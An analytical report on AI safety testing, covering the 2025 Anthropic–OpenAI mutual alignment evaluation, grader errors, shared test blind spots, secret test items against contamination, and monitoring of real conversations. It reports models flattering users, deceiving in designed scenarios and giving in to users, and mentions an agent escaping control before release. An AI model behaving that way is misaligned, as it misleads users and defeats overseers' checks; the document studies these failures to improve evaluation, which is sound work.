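The network completed its first guide for outside testers in July. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guide covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and keep proper records. This is a sound basis for a common procedure, but a regulator would still have to decide what score is safe enough.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

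In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some outside filters switched off. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, and OpenAI (2025) published its own on the same day.

Anthropic and OpenAI both found undesirable behaviour in both companies' models, and both rated OpenAI's o3 highly. Anthropic thought every model except o3, its own included, had some problem with flattery. OpenAI ran 13 scenarios designed to elicit deception or other forbidden conduct, 100 times each, and found almost no overall difference between the two companies' models.

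Anthropic's and OpenAI's results agreed less about particular models. In its summary, Anthropic judged OpenAI's o4-mini as well behaved as its own models or better, but o4-mini was among the weaker performers in OpenAI's deception scenarios. In an Anthropic test where an AI auditor investigated each model 50 times without a fixed list of scenarios, even o3 was no better than Anthropic's Claude 4 models at resisting harmful requests.

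Each company had built many of its tests around its own models' known weaknesses. OpenAI's staff had found the prompts for one test by probing OpenAI's models and then ran them on Claude, so Claude's good results were partly to be expected. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with a text-only tool-use system it had designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with this system in about 6% of all transcripts, which Anthropic attributed to its own set-up.

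Grading also caused problems. In a test of resistance to harmful requests, OpenAI's automatic grader scored Claude slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the replies, OpenAI concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which often failed to recognise a polite change of subject as a refusal. A regulator using the raw scores would have ranked the companies largely on the grader's mistakes. Both reports are more believable because OpenAI had no commercial reason to point this out and Anthropic had none to publish o3's good results.

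Anthropic warned that its absolute scores meant little because they depended on a "fairly arbitrary" set of 250 starting prompts. It thought its tests of harmful conduct by agents were best read as "existence proofs" that a model will do something under certain conditions. That suggests courts should usually give a well-documented failure more weight than a pass, because one verified transcript can prove that a model is capable of a failure, and a model may pass only because nobody tried the right prompt.

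### One test, one blind spot

A common test can leave every developer with the same gap. Suppose there are ten kinds of dangerous situation and the standard covers six. All the developers will work on those six and may have little reason to look at the other four. If three testers instead each independently chose six kinds at random, the chance that all of them missed a particular kind would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so on average they would all miss fewer than one of the ten kinds.

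Testers are not fully independent in practice. The network's third exercise took most of its fraud and privacy tasks from public benchmarks, and only Kenya contributed a new set. Testers who use the same AI model as a grader would also share its errors. Regulators could reduce the overlap by setting one definition of failure and one scoring rule, while requiring each tester to write some of its own test situations. This year AISI and OpenAI ranked the same two OpenAI models in opposite orders, which was a useful sign that they were measuring different things.

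Comparing a model's results on secret and published test items would show whether its developer had trained on the published ones. If a model gave in to users in 2% of the published conversations but 9% of the secret ones, the published result would be a poor measure of how often it gives in. The Canadian institute recommends openness in general but would withhold some sensitive material, partly to avoid contamination, according to UK AISI's account of the July meeting.

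Keeping a test secret makes it harder for outsiders to check, and the separate audit of SWE-Bench Pro was possible only because its tasks were public. A developer accused of failing would also want to see the questions. An independent panel could inspect the secret questions, a court could let the developer's experts examine them in confidence, and the testers could publish each set when they retired it.

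Monitoring after release can reveal failures that laboratory tests have not covered. Many European diesel cars that passed a common laboratory test gave off several times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, and the EU added tests in traffic from 2017. The equivalent for a chatbot is to examine samples of real conversations while protecting users' privacy.

A test of 500 conversations would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000. A chatbot that holds a million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily, but they would be hard to find. If 1,000 of the million conversations went wrong, an automatic monitor that caught 80% of these and also flagged 1% of the harmless ones would flag 10,790 conversations, of which only 800, or about 7%, would be real failures. Staff who read 1,000 of the flagged conversations would find about 74 real cases.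 That is a poor way to measure the failure rate, but it would give the drafters dozens of new situations for the next version of the test.

Comparing test results with a fair sample of real conversations would show whether the test predicts how chatbots behave in use. If one chatbot did better than another in the test but worse in real conversations, the regulator should change the test before enforcing it further. This comparison is impossible for models that people download and run privately, and it comes too late for an agent that escapes before release. In those cases, the developer's own controls and records matter more than any test score.
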